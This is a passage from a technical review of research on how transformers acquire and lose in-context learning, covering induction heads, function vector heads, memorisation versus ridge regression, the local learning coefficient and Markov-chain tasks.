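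This qualifies the results of Chan and colleagues. Varied drawings help in-context learning appear because they make memorising harder, but variation within a single prompt also makes the model more likely to stop using in-context learning later.

### An account based on learning speeds

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains the same rise and fall without shared parts. The network has one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each of *K* items is a random vector with a fixed label of +1 or −1, and each prompt has *N* labelled items, usually 100, including the item the network must label. Because an item and its label share a token, the network doesn't need a previous-token head.

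They assume that the attention layer does all the in-context learning, that the MLP does all the memorising, and that the network adds the two outputs. They describe the attention layer with just two numbers, *β* for how sharply it attends to the matching item and *w* for how strongly it passes on that item's label. Early in training these change at the rates

d*w*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)(*e*^*β* − *c*₂*w*) and d*β*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*) · *w* · *e*^*β*

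Here *c*₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and *c*₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on the MLP. As the MLP memorises more items, *c*₁ falls from about one half towards zero, and both rates fall with it. The two parts compete even though they share no weights, because any error that one removes can no longer train the other. If the MLP finishes memorising first, in-context learning never appears.

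Whether the model learns in context or memorises depends on which it learns to do faster. The time in-context learning needs is proportional to the prompt length, *N*, and Nguyen and Reddy measured that the MLP's memorising time grows as *K*^0.7, where *K* is the number of items to memorise. The threshold *K* above which in-context learning wins should therefore grow as *N*^(1/0.7), or *N*^1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. Predicting this exponent is a more demanding test of the explanation than reproducing the shape of a curve. For prompts of 100 items, the threshold was about 10,000. Near it, some random seeds led to in-context learning and others to memorising, with few cases in between. The MLP could memorise 50,000 items, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why in-context learning won.

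Once the attention layer solves the task, there is little error left and the MLP memorises very slowly. In this theory, in-context learning fades only if there is a penalty on large values of *w*. The penalty and the remaining benefit of *w* balance when

*w* · *e*^*w* = *c*₃/*λ*

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *c*₃ measures how much error the MLP would make alone. With *λ* at 0.001, *w* is about 5.2 when *c*₃ is 1, but only 0.57 when *c*₃ has fallen to 0.001. As the MLP memorises the last items, the attention layer is no longer worth its penalty. Without a penalty, *w* keeps growing.

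This agrees with one result from 2023, that a penalty on the MLP layers preserves in-context learning and a penalty on the attention layers doesn't. But the 2023 models also lost in-context learning with no penalty at all. The theory with shared parts predicts this, and Nguyen and Reddy's theory doesn't. However, Nguyen and Reddy's experiments could hardly have revealed the hybrid. Their prompts had 100 examples and only two labels, so both labels were practically always present, and the hybrid would give the same answers as pure memorising. In both accounts, in-context learning appears first because it is faster to learn, and each account may be right about its own network.

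Fading also occurs in other artificial tasks, including regression, usually when the training data has a moderate number of different tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) report evidence in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that fading doesn't occur above a certain number of tasks, however long training lasts.

### What one checkpoint would reveal

A researcher who had only the final two-layer model could still work out the hybrid strategy. Swapping the labels would show that the model ignores the pairings in the prompt, and ablation would identify the heads responsible. But the researcher would find no direct sign that the model had once learned new labels from its prompts, or that its second-layer heads had begun as induction heads.

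The final two-layer model depends heavily on both layers, even though a one-layer model can learn the hybrid, and this is a clue to its earlier in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy on prompts that pair the correct label with another character fell from 98.7% to 57.5%. This made them suspect a connection with induction heads, which depend on the first layer in the same way. The clue was a good reason to look at earlier checkpoints, but it couldn't show by itself that the model had once learned in context, since a network might come to use both layers without ever having done so.

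A researcher who examined the model after 5 million sequences would find a working induction circuit, and ablation would confirm that the model relied on it. Neither finding would hold for the finished model. Similarly, in-context learning looked stable in the 2022 experiments because training stopped too early. Saving more checkpoints from those runs would not have revealed the decline, which came only with longer training.

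### Evidence from language models

Large language models still learn from their prompts after very long training, and Olsson and colleagues saw no late decline in the token-loss difference. In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had documented fading in large language models. They suggested that natural language's huge vocabulary, in which most words are rare, delays fading, but warned that it might eventually appear as developers train small models for longer. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) followed language models through training and found competition between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one from examples. In-context performance fluctuated but also improved.

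*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a related loss after pre-training. Models can become worse at using information in the prompt when developers train them further to follow instructions. Few of the instructions in the three datasets it examined depended on such information, so the training did little to reinforce its use. This loss comes from a change in the training data, whereas in the label task the ability fades while the data stays the same.

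Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) report the closest parallel in *Dual Process Learning*. They studied public checkpoints of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell nouns from adjectives using BERT's internal vectors. Then they gave BERT sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy", so only a word's position could reveal its part of speech. On average across three random seeds, the probe's accuracy rose early in BERT's training and fell to chance by the end. In sentences like "The happy is dog", the probe increasingly classified words by their usual part of speech rather than their position.

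Anand and colleagues also found that context added less and less to the information already contained in a word's own vector. Like a shrinking token-loss difference, this could happen without any loss of ability. The test with random vectors is more direct, but late in training a random vector may be so unlike any real word's vector that the network handles it badly for that reason alone. The test also measures grammar in a fixed sentence pattern, not few-shot accuracy. Anand and colleagues report the same rise and fall in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. In small models trained on an artificial version of the task, they prevented the decline by repeatedly resetting the word vectors during training, which stopped the models from relying on what they had memorised about each word.

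## Induction heads that turn into function vector heads

In the label task of the last section, attention heads that began as induction heads later changed roles. Similarly, in language models, many of the heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy at the end of training behaved like induction heads early on. By the end, they output a function vector, an internal representation of the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate.

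### What a function vector is

The answer to the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Peru: Lima, Egypt:" is "Cairo", which is not in the prompt, so no head can copy it. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals, then retrieve Egypt's capital from its weights. In 2023, Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that a model represents such a task as a compact vector, which comes from a small number of attention heads. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes it perform the task even without useful examples.

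Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads. They used Todd and colleagues' method to give every head a function vector score:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Lima, Peru: Athens, Egypt:".
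3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, first normally and then with the head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The score is the increase in the probability of the right answer.

Suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled examples, and 0.25 when the head's average output is in place. The head's score on this prompt is 0.15. Yin and Steinhardt used prompts with ten examples each and averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks.

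They also tested the vectors themselves. For each task, they added up the average outputs of the highest-scoring 2% of heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model's layers. In most models, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

### Removing one kind of head while sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 finished models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. Their 45 tasks included translating words, giving antonyms and picking the animal out of a list. In each model, they counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads.

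In seven of the models, no head was both an induction head and a function vector head, and the overlap was only 5–15% in the others. But in most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score. Ablating many heads of one kind will therefore also ablate some of the other kind.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. For example, to remove 50 induction heads from Pythia 6.9B, they would take the heads with the highest induction scores, skipping any in the top 2% by function vector score, which is about 20 of the model's 1,024 heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads this way, replacing each head's output with its average across the tasks. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and the other 19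 to measure few-shot accuracy.

Without exclusion, removing either kind of head hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function vector heads hurt it most. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did little more damage than removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did serious damage. The difference between removing the two kinds grew with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were similar.

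The comparison favours function vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads for where they attend in repeated random text. Scoring heads on some tasks and testing them on others only partly removes this advantage. But the advantage doesn't explain why removing induction heads did so little harm compared with removing random heads.

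In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated these ablations on three models of about 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, one had started with four layers and grown by duplicating them during training, and one ran some of its layers twice on every input. In all three, few-shot accuracy depended more on function vector heads than on induction heads. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did, so how much a model relies on each kind of head depends on how developers build it as well as on its size.

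### Why the choice of measure matters most

In Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads.

Kapl and colleagues found a likely reason when they measured the loss at every position after removing 9% of the heads. The damage from removing function vector heads appeared early in the text and then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Damage that is equal at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out in the token-loss difference. For example, if removing function vector heads raised the loss by 0.30 at both positions, the difference would not change. If removing induction heads raised the loss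 by 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.20 at the 500th, the difference would fall by 0.15, even though the model without function vector heads would predict worse at both positions.

This greatly narrows the 2022 claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, and induction heads matter for that. But few-shot accuracy, which is what most researchers now mean by in-context learning, depends mainly on other heads, at least in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason for the conflicting results. The other reasons they give are that earlier ablations did not consider the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads, and that some earlier studies used only small models.

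Crosbie and Shutova's ablations of induction heads lowered few-shot performance itself, so the choice of measure can't explain the conflict with their results. Overlap between induction heads and function vector heads might explain it. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations also lowered few-shot performance until they spared the function vector heads, so part of the earlier effect probably came from heads that did both jobs. But Crosbie and Shutova saw large effects on abstract patterns, where matching and copying may be more useful than in natural-language tasks such as translation.

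### The same heads during training

The evidence so far came from finished models, but Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. With so few checkpoints, these timings are rough, but Kapl and colleagues also saw function vector heads emerge later than induction heads.

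Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads and found that many strong function vector heads had early induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. No function vector head turned into an induction head, though function vector heads appeared later and so had less time to change. Xu saw some induction heads in Pythia 1B turn into attention sinks instead.

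In the finished models, function vector heads had unusually high induction scores, which hinted at this history. But two kinds of head can share a trait without one having developed from the other, and only the checkpoints showed that individual heads had changed roles.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in finished models, so the checkpoints did not show what the model relied on at each stage of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function vector heads did. Induction heads may have caused this early improvement, especially on tasks where the answer is somewhere in the prompt. Or the models may just have been learning more words and facts. Ablating heads at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would help distinguish these explanations.

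### Precursor or mixed role

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why function vector heads start out with high induction scores. One is that a model first learns the simpler induction mechanism, which then helps it learn the more complex function vector mechanism. The new mechanism would gradually take over because it works better. This fits the order in which the heads appear, the one-way change from induction heads to function vector heads, and the tendency of function vector heads to be in slightly later layers, where a more abstract computation might belong. But it doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

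The other conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention is divided among more functions, even though they still perform induction. This would explain why induction scores and function vector scores are related in fully trained models. Yin and Steinhardt's main objection is that removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still does great damage, which suggests that these heads can work without induction.

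This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the exclusion spared only the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores. A function vector head with a higher induction score than 95% of all heads could still be removed, and scores that high are typical of function vector heads. Many of the removed heads may therefore have been doing some induction.

The precursor conjecture also contains two claims. The first is that individual heads change roles, which the checkpoints support. The second is that a model needs induction heads to develop function vector heads. Ablating a finished model can't test this second claim, because ablation shows only what the model relies on after training. The direct test is to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form. Yin and Steinhardt left this test to future work.

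### Training with fewer induction heads

Şahin and colleagues have since come close to this experiment with their model that learned nothing from tokens that induction could predict. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and induction heads developed gradually over 1,800 steps instead of suddenly. Of the ten heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. Function vector heads still developed, and the model still depended on them for few-shot tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

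So function vector heads don't need a sudden phase of strong induction, but they might still need some induction. Şahin and colleagues suggest that some matching of earlier tokens survived because models learn previous-token heads for other reasons, such as joining pieces of words, and later heads can use their output.

To test this, they inserted the fourth layer's output from the ordinary model after 5,000 training steps into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads therefore have a slight tendency towards induction before training, and a function vector head could pass through a weak induction stage even in the altered model. A stricter experiment would clamp attention throughout training so that no head could match earlier tokens.

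### Three stages in OLMo 2

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied few-shot tasks with arbitrary labels. In one prompt, two sentences about food have the label "foo", two positive reviews have the label "bar", and the model must label another sentence about food.

They worked out the circuit in three fully trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. At each label, some heads record what kind of sentence came before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, other heads find the labels of similar sentences and copy them, much like induction heads that match by meaning. A separate signal indicates whether any label has occurred twice. Without it, the copying heads mostly attend to the first token, and the model often gives no label.

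Gao and Gao then looked for three abilities in checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models:

| Ability | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a label that occurs twice | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion |
| Withholding a label when none occurs twice | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
| Choosing the right label even when none occurs twice | Not by 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

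Gao and Gao conclude that the abilities develop in this order, but neither model shows all three arriving one after another. The smaller model never acquired the last ability, and the larger one already had the first two at its earliest checkpoint. Each result also comes from only 30 prompts. They compare part of their circuit to a function vector, but they used their own measures instead of function vector scores. Their results support the broader idea that copying comes before matching by meaning, but not the claim that the same heads switch from copying to matching by meaning.

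They also trained small transformers to learn why the signal for repeated labels exists. In six runs where the examples always revealed the right label, the signal never formed. They then made the correct answer unpredictable whenever no label was repeated, so that a repeated label was the only sign that the examples were worth using. Four of five runs learned this task, and all four developed the signal. The analysis of the three finished models had shown what the signal does, and these training runs suggested why it might exist.

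### When the answer can't be copied

In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues trained a small model with two attention layers on a task that copying can't solve. The task had three sets of labels for the same 64 items, so an item might be labelled 17 in one set, 42 in another and 8 in the third. Each prompt gave four items with their labels from one set, then a different item to label. The model had to recognise the set from the examples and recall the new item's label in that set.

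With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps:

1. At 30–40%, the model ignored the examples and guessed among the item's possible labels.
2. At about 75%, it also used which labels were in the prompt, but not which items they belonged to.
3. At 100%, it connected each item with its label and used the pairs to identify the set.

To see how labels alone can help, take a simpler version with two sets in which no two items share a label. If K's label is either 17 or 42, and 17 already belongs to another item in the prompt, the answer must be 42. With *n* items and four examples, this strategy gives an accuracy of

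½ + 2/(*n* − 1)

which is 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues found almost exactly these accuracies when they restricted a model to this strategy. It offers little advantage when there are many items, and in the original task, models with 128 or 256 items skipped this stage.

The same strategy shows that the function vector score may miss some useful heads. Shuffling the labels within a prompt doesn't change which labels appear in it. A head that uses only this information would behave much the same on correct and shuffled prompts, so it would probably get a low score even if it helps the model.

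In the final circuit, the first layer joins each item to its label, as a previous-token head does for an induction head. The second layer then combines the pairs instead of copying one label. Minegishi and colleagues see the shared joining step as a sign that learning to copy could help a model learn to infer tasks. But the examples in this experiment never included the item to be labeled. The model learned the joining step without the match an induction head usually copies from, so induction was not a necessary precursor, at least in this small model.

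With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because the heads specialised in different strategies at the same time. One ignored the examples while the other learned to use them, but the second head's attention patterns still changed abruptly. The gradual rise in Pythia's function vector scores might hide similar jumps, since Yin and Steinhardt averaged many heads and had only eight checkpoints per model.

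## Regression and Markov-chain tasks: which method is learned, and when

To find out which strategy a model uses, researchers usually have to build special prompts or examine its internals. For a few simple tasks, they can instead calculate the ideal predictions for each strategy and see which ones the model's predictions resemble. This makes it practical to compare many training runs. Some researchers have used these tasks to look for a general rule that predicts which strategy a model will learn, and when, without following its circuits through training.

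### Two ideal solutions to a regression task

In a linear regression task, each prompt has a hidden list of coefficients, *w*. The model sees examples that pair an input *x*, a list of random numbers, with a value *y*, and must predict *y* for a new *x*. Each *y* is the sum of the numbers in *x*, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus some noise. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of *M* coefficient lists, or "tasks". Every prompt had new inputs and noise, so a model could memorise the tasks but not the answers.

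The best method for the training tasks is to compare the examples with every memorised task and average the tasks according to how well they fit:

*ŵ* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(*y*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ)² / 2*σ*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the noise, and the shares *p*ᵢ add up to one. The best method for new tasks is ridge regression, which fits the examples directly and pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero:

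*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

Each row of *X* is one example's input, *y* lists the examples' values, and *I* is the identity matrix. This method is optimal if new tasks come from the same normal distribution as the training tasks.

Suppose there is one coefficient, the training tasks are *w* = 1 and *w* = 2, and *σ*² is 0.25. After a single example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1.8, the memorising method estimates *w* at 1.77 and ridge regression at 1.44. If the true value is 2, the memorising method is clearly better. But if a new task has *w* = −1 and the example is *x* = 1 and *y* = −1, ridge regression estimates −0.80, while the memorising method estimates 1.00 because its estimates can't fall outside the range of its stored tasks.

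### The number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on tasks with eight coefficients and up to 16 examples per prompt. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model's predictions closely matched those of the memorising method, and the model did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

They then gave the model more training sequences without adding any tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training brought the model closer to the memorising method. Above it, more training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising method always has the lower training loss when the number of tasks is finite. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of coefficients doubled, which is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of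 tasks needed to cover the possibilities.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the model was still memorising, but storing so many tasks that each was blurred. They replaced each task in the memorising formula with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred method. A lack of time to memorise doesn't seem to explain the result either, because when they trained a smaller model for four times as long, its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while extra layers or longer vectors raised it in the smaller model.

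These comparisons of finished models showed how behavior varied with the number of tasks. The learning curves also showed that, below the threshold, the smaller model's predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The time to this turning point grew roughly as *M*^0.47, where *M* is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. Above 1,024 tasks, no turning point appeared within two million steps.

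### Models that approach ridge regression and leave

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this detour more closely. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, all from the same initial weights, and varied the number of tasks.

| Training tasks | Course of training |
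|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Towards memorising, with a partial turn towards ridge regression at 6 and 8 |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then to memorising |
| 182 and 256 | Towards ridge regression, then to somewhere between the two |
| 362 or more | Towards ridge regression, where the model stayed |

The models did best on new tasks at about step 2,600 with 16 training tasks, and at about step 14,700 with 128. The threshold was far lower than in the 2023 study, but the two studies differed in model size and shape, noise, and batch size.

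Carroll and colleagues also looked for the detour without assuming which two methods were competing. They recorded every model's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied. The second of these directions tracked the difference between memorising and ridge regression. This is only supporting evidence, because the first two directions captured just 27.5% of the variation, and the same analysis can produce curves with turning points from random movement alone. Carroll and colleagues trusted the result because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same time as the curve.

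A finished model trained on 128 tasks gives memorised answers, like the image-label models that lost their in-context learning, and you can't tell from its predictions that it once handled new tasks much better. But here both methods use the examples in the prompt, and the model's ability to learn an unfamiliar task from them fades.

### Measuring how complex a solution is

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with an idea from developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's mechanisms form during training. Hoogland and coauthors proposed this research programme in 2023. Much of it builds on singular learning theory, which deals with models where many different weights produce the same behaviour.

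Its main measurement is the local learning coefficient, *λ*, which describes how complex a solution is. The weight settings near a trained solution whose loss is at most *ε* above the minimum form a region, and its volume shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ* as *ε* gets smaller. For a single weight *w* with a loss of *w*², the region has a width of 2*ε*^0.5, so *λ* is 0.5. A loss of *w*⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so the width is 2*ε*^0.25 and *λ* is 0.25. A weight that can change freely without affecting the loss adds nothing to *λ*. A solution with a lower *λ* is simpler in the sense that more of the nearby weight settings work about as well.

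Researchers can't calculate this volume for a real network, so they sample nearby weights with a random walk that favours low loss:

*λ* ≈ *c* × (average loss of the nearby weights − loss of the trained weights)

Carroll and colleagues set *c* to 30. If the nearby weights do almost as well as the trained ones, the estimate is low. The mathematical definition applies only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training may not be at one. Researchers have found that the estimates are still stable at such checkpoints if the walk stays close to its starting point.

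### When a more complex solution wins

The coefficient matters because of a result about Bayesian learning, in which the learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After *n* data points, the learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

*nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *L* is the solution's average loss and log is the natural logarithm. The cost of a higher loss grows in proportion to *n*, while the cost of complexity grows much more slowly. A simple but less accurate solution can therefore win at first and lose later.

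Suppose the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower than the simple one's, but its coefficient is 5 higher. The two are equally good when 0.01*n* = 5 log *n*, at about *n* = 4,170.

| *n* | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss | Cost of the complex solution's extra complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
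| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | Complex |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Complex |

The change is quite sharp because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the two costs. At 3,500 data points, the simple solution is about 330 times as probable as the complex one. At 5,000, the complex solution is over 1,600 times as probable as the simple one, although the kind of data hasn't changed. These figures assume that smaller terms in the full formula cancel out.

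This account can explain each course of training in Carroll and colleagues' regression experiment. With very few tasks, memorising is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the model should not learn ridge regression first. With more tasks, memorising is still more accurate but becomes more complex than ridge regression, so the model should learn ridge regression first and switch to memorising later. Adding further tasks delays the switch, because it shrinks the accuracy advantage of memorising and increases its complexity. If the loss gap in the example fell to 0.005 and the complexity gap rose to 10, the switch would move from about 4,170 to about 19,800.

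Carroll and colleagues checked these assumptions on their trained models. The loss gap between the two ideal methods did shrink as the number of tasks increased. The estimated complexity of the memorising models rose and passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour began. But the estimate stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, possibly because the models memorised larger sets only imperfectly. With many tasks, no model ended up memorising, so they could not measure the complexity of a memorising solution.

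This test of a theory about training used finished models. The detour was visible only in the checkpoints, but the complexities that are supposed to explain it came from comparing models trained on different numbers of tasks. When Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity during training, they found a spike at about the expected time for some of the smaller task sets that produced the detour. For the larger ones they found no clear spike, perhaps because other changes in the networks masked it.

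### Bayesian data and gradient descent

One objection is that *n* counts data points for a Bayesian learner, while a neural network is trained in steps of gradient descent. A Bayesian learner compares all possible weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach a better solution elsewhere. The formula also doesn't equate 4,170 data points with 4,170 training steps.

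Carroll and colleagues accept this, but reply that a similar trade-off seems to shape gradient descent, although the exact rule is unknown. Earlier experiments with small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) found that Bayesian learning and gradient descent both jumped between solutions, with sudden changes in the local learning coefficient. In physics and biology, too, flat regions in the landscape that governs a system often influence how it develops.

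This reply reasonably defends the order in which solutions appear, but not when in training each one appears. Even the order has an important exception. With enough data, a Bayesian learner would always eventually memorise a finite set of tasks, because the loss term comes to dominate. But Carroll and colleagues' models stayed with ridge regression when trained on 362 or more tasks.

Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations but reach no firm conclusion. The models may have been too small to memorise that many tasks well enough, and smaller architectures did have slightly lower thresholds. They may have needed longer training, though near the threshold they did best on new tasks long before training ended. They may also have lost the ability to change, since many weights in a similar model collapsed towards zero late in training. Or gradient descent may follow a different rule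 from Bayesian learning at this point.

### Stages found without knowing the circuit

Researchers can also use the local learning coefficient to look for changes they had not predicted. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it throughout the training of two small transformers. One had about 50,000 parameters and learned regression with new coefficients in every sequence. The other was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about three million parameters, the kind in which Anthropic's researchers first analyzed induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for what had changed in each stage.

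| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and the gain from context grew |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | It learned to predict zero, the best answer without using the context |
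| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | It improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones |

Each model also had a final stage in which the researchers found no significant change. Other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, standard measurements of the loss's curvature did not clearly show the boundaries between stages.

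The stage boundaries match the development of the induction circuit well but not exactly. Previous-token heads kept getting stronger during the stage in which induction heads appeared. The heads in both layers had started to work together before step 6,500, when the circuit was not yet measurable in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The boundaries therefore mark periods of large change rather than the start of the circuit.

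Unlike the prefix-matching score and other progress measures, this method doesn't require a researcher to know the circuit in advance. But the coefficient shows only that something about the solution's complexity changed. Hoogland and colleagues identified the induction heads with tests that earlier researchers had developed on finished models. They also found only a correlation, and they expect a single number for the whole network to miss many smaller changes.

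Some of Hoogland and colleagues' results don't fit the idea that models move from simple solutions to complex ones. The coefficient fell in the language model while previous-token heads were developing, and in the regression model during the long period when it became less reliable on large inputs. In that period, many weights in the regression model's normalisation layers, which rescale its activations, went to zero. The network then became insensitive to many of its other weights, which could account for part of the fall. The free-energy formula allows a model to become simpler at the same loss, but Hoogland and colleagues say that these stages are not yet fully explained.

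### From single states to pairs

Both models in that study learned to predict without the context before they learned to use it. In 2024, Edelman and coauthors studied a similar progression within in-context learning by training transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The models first predicted from how often each state had occurred in the sequence, then switched to using how often each pair of neighbouring states had occurred.

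In the sequence "A B A B A C A", for example, four of the seven states are A, so a model that counts single states gives A the highest probability, 57%, even though A has never followed A. A model that counts pairs gives B a probability of 67% and C 33%, because B followed A twice and C followed it once. To do this, it needs a statistical induction head, which finds all earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them, instead of copying a single successor.

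Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of *K* Markov chains, each with ten states. A model can then also memorise the chains, work out from the sequence which chain it is seeing, and use the stored probabilities. Memorising requires fewer states in the prompt to predict well, but doesn't work for new chains. Depending on *K* and the training time, the models used one of four methods:

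| Method | How it predicts | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| General, single states | From how often each state occurred | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and an MLP turns the average into a prediction |
| General, pairs | From what followed the current state earlier | A statistical induction head |
| Memorising, single states | Recognises the chain from the frequency of each state | The MLPs combine the same average with the current state and retrieve the stored probabilities |
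| Memorising, pairs | Recognises the chain from the frequency of each pair | A "task recognition head" |

Gibson and colleagues traced these circuits by ablating one connection at a time. Networks restricted to slightly modified versions of the circuits kept much of their performance.

The task recognition head resembles the function vector mechanism in language models. The first attention layer identifies neighbouring pairs, and the first MLP converts each pair into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a single task vector, which the second MLP combines with the current state to predict. When Gibson and colleagues patched the task vector from one chain's sequence into a sequence from another chain, the model predicted according to the first chain.

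In both pair methods, the first attention layer attends to the previous state, as it does in an induction circuit. Someone who examined only that layer could therefore mistake a memorising model for one with an induction head. The two models differ in the second layer, which attends to matches in the induction model and averages over the whole sequence in the memorising one.

### Why the switch to pairs is sudden

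All the models began by predicting from single-state frequencies. When there were enough chains to make memorising them slow, the training loss plateaued, then fell abruptly as the statistical induction head formed. To explain this, Gibson and colleagues used the symmetry between states to simplify the network until two numbers described most of what happened during training. These were *δ*, which sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and *β*, which sets how strongly the second layer attends to earlier matches.

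As in the induction circuits described earlier, neither part helps much without the other, and a rough calculation suggests that the loss starts to fall only when both numbers grow together. But the loss would fall just as well if both became negative, which would take the model away from an induction head, so the calculation can't explain why models reliably form one.

A more careful calculation found two weak statistical biases that push both numbers in the right direction:

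d*δ*/d*t* ≈ *F*/3*N* and d*β*/d*t* ≈ *I* · *H*/3*N*

*N* is the length of the sequence, *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*, and *F* and *I* are positive numbers that depend on the chains. The push on *δ* exists because the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the same as the state before the current one. In this experiment *F* is only about 0.08. The push on *β* comes from states that often follow the current one. At each earlier occurrence of such a state, the average of everything before it contains slightly more of the current state than usual, which is enough to reward some matching.

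So the loss plateau has a slight slope, and the model moves slowly down it until *δ* and *β* reach about 1. The exponentials in the attention formula then make the loss fall steeply. The time spent on the plateau is roughly proportional to *N*/*H*, so going from 256 to 512 states would make it about 80% longer.

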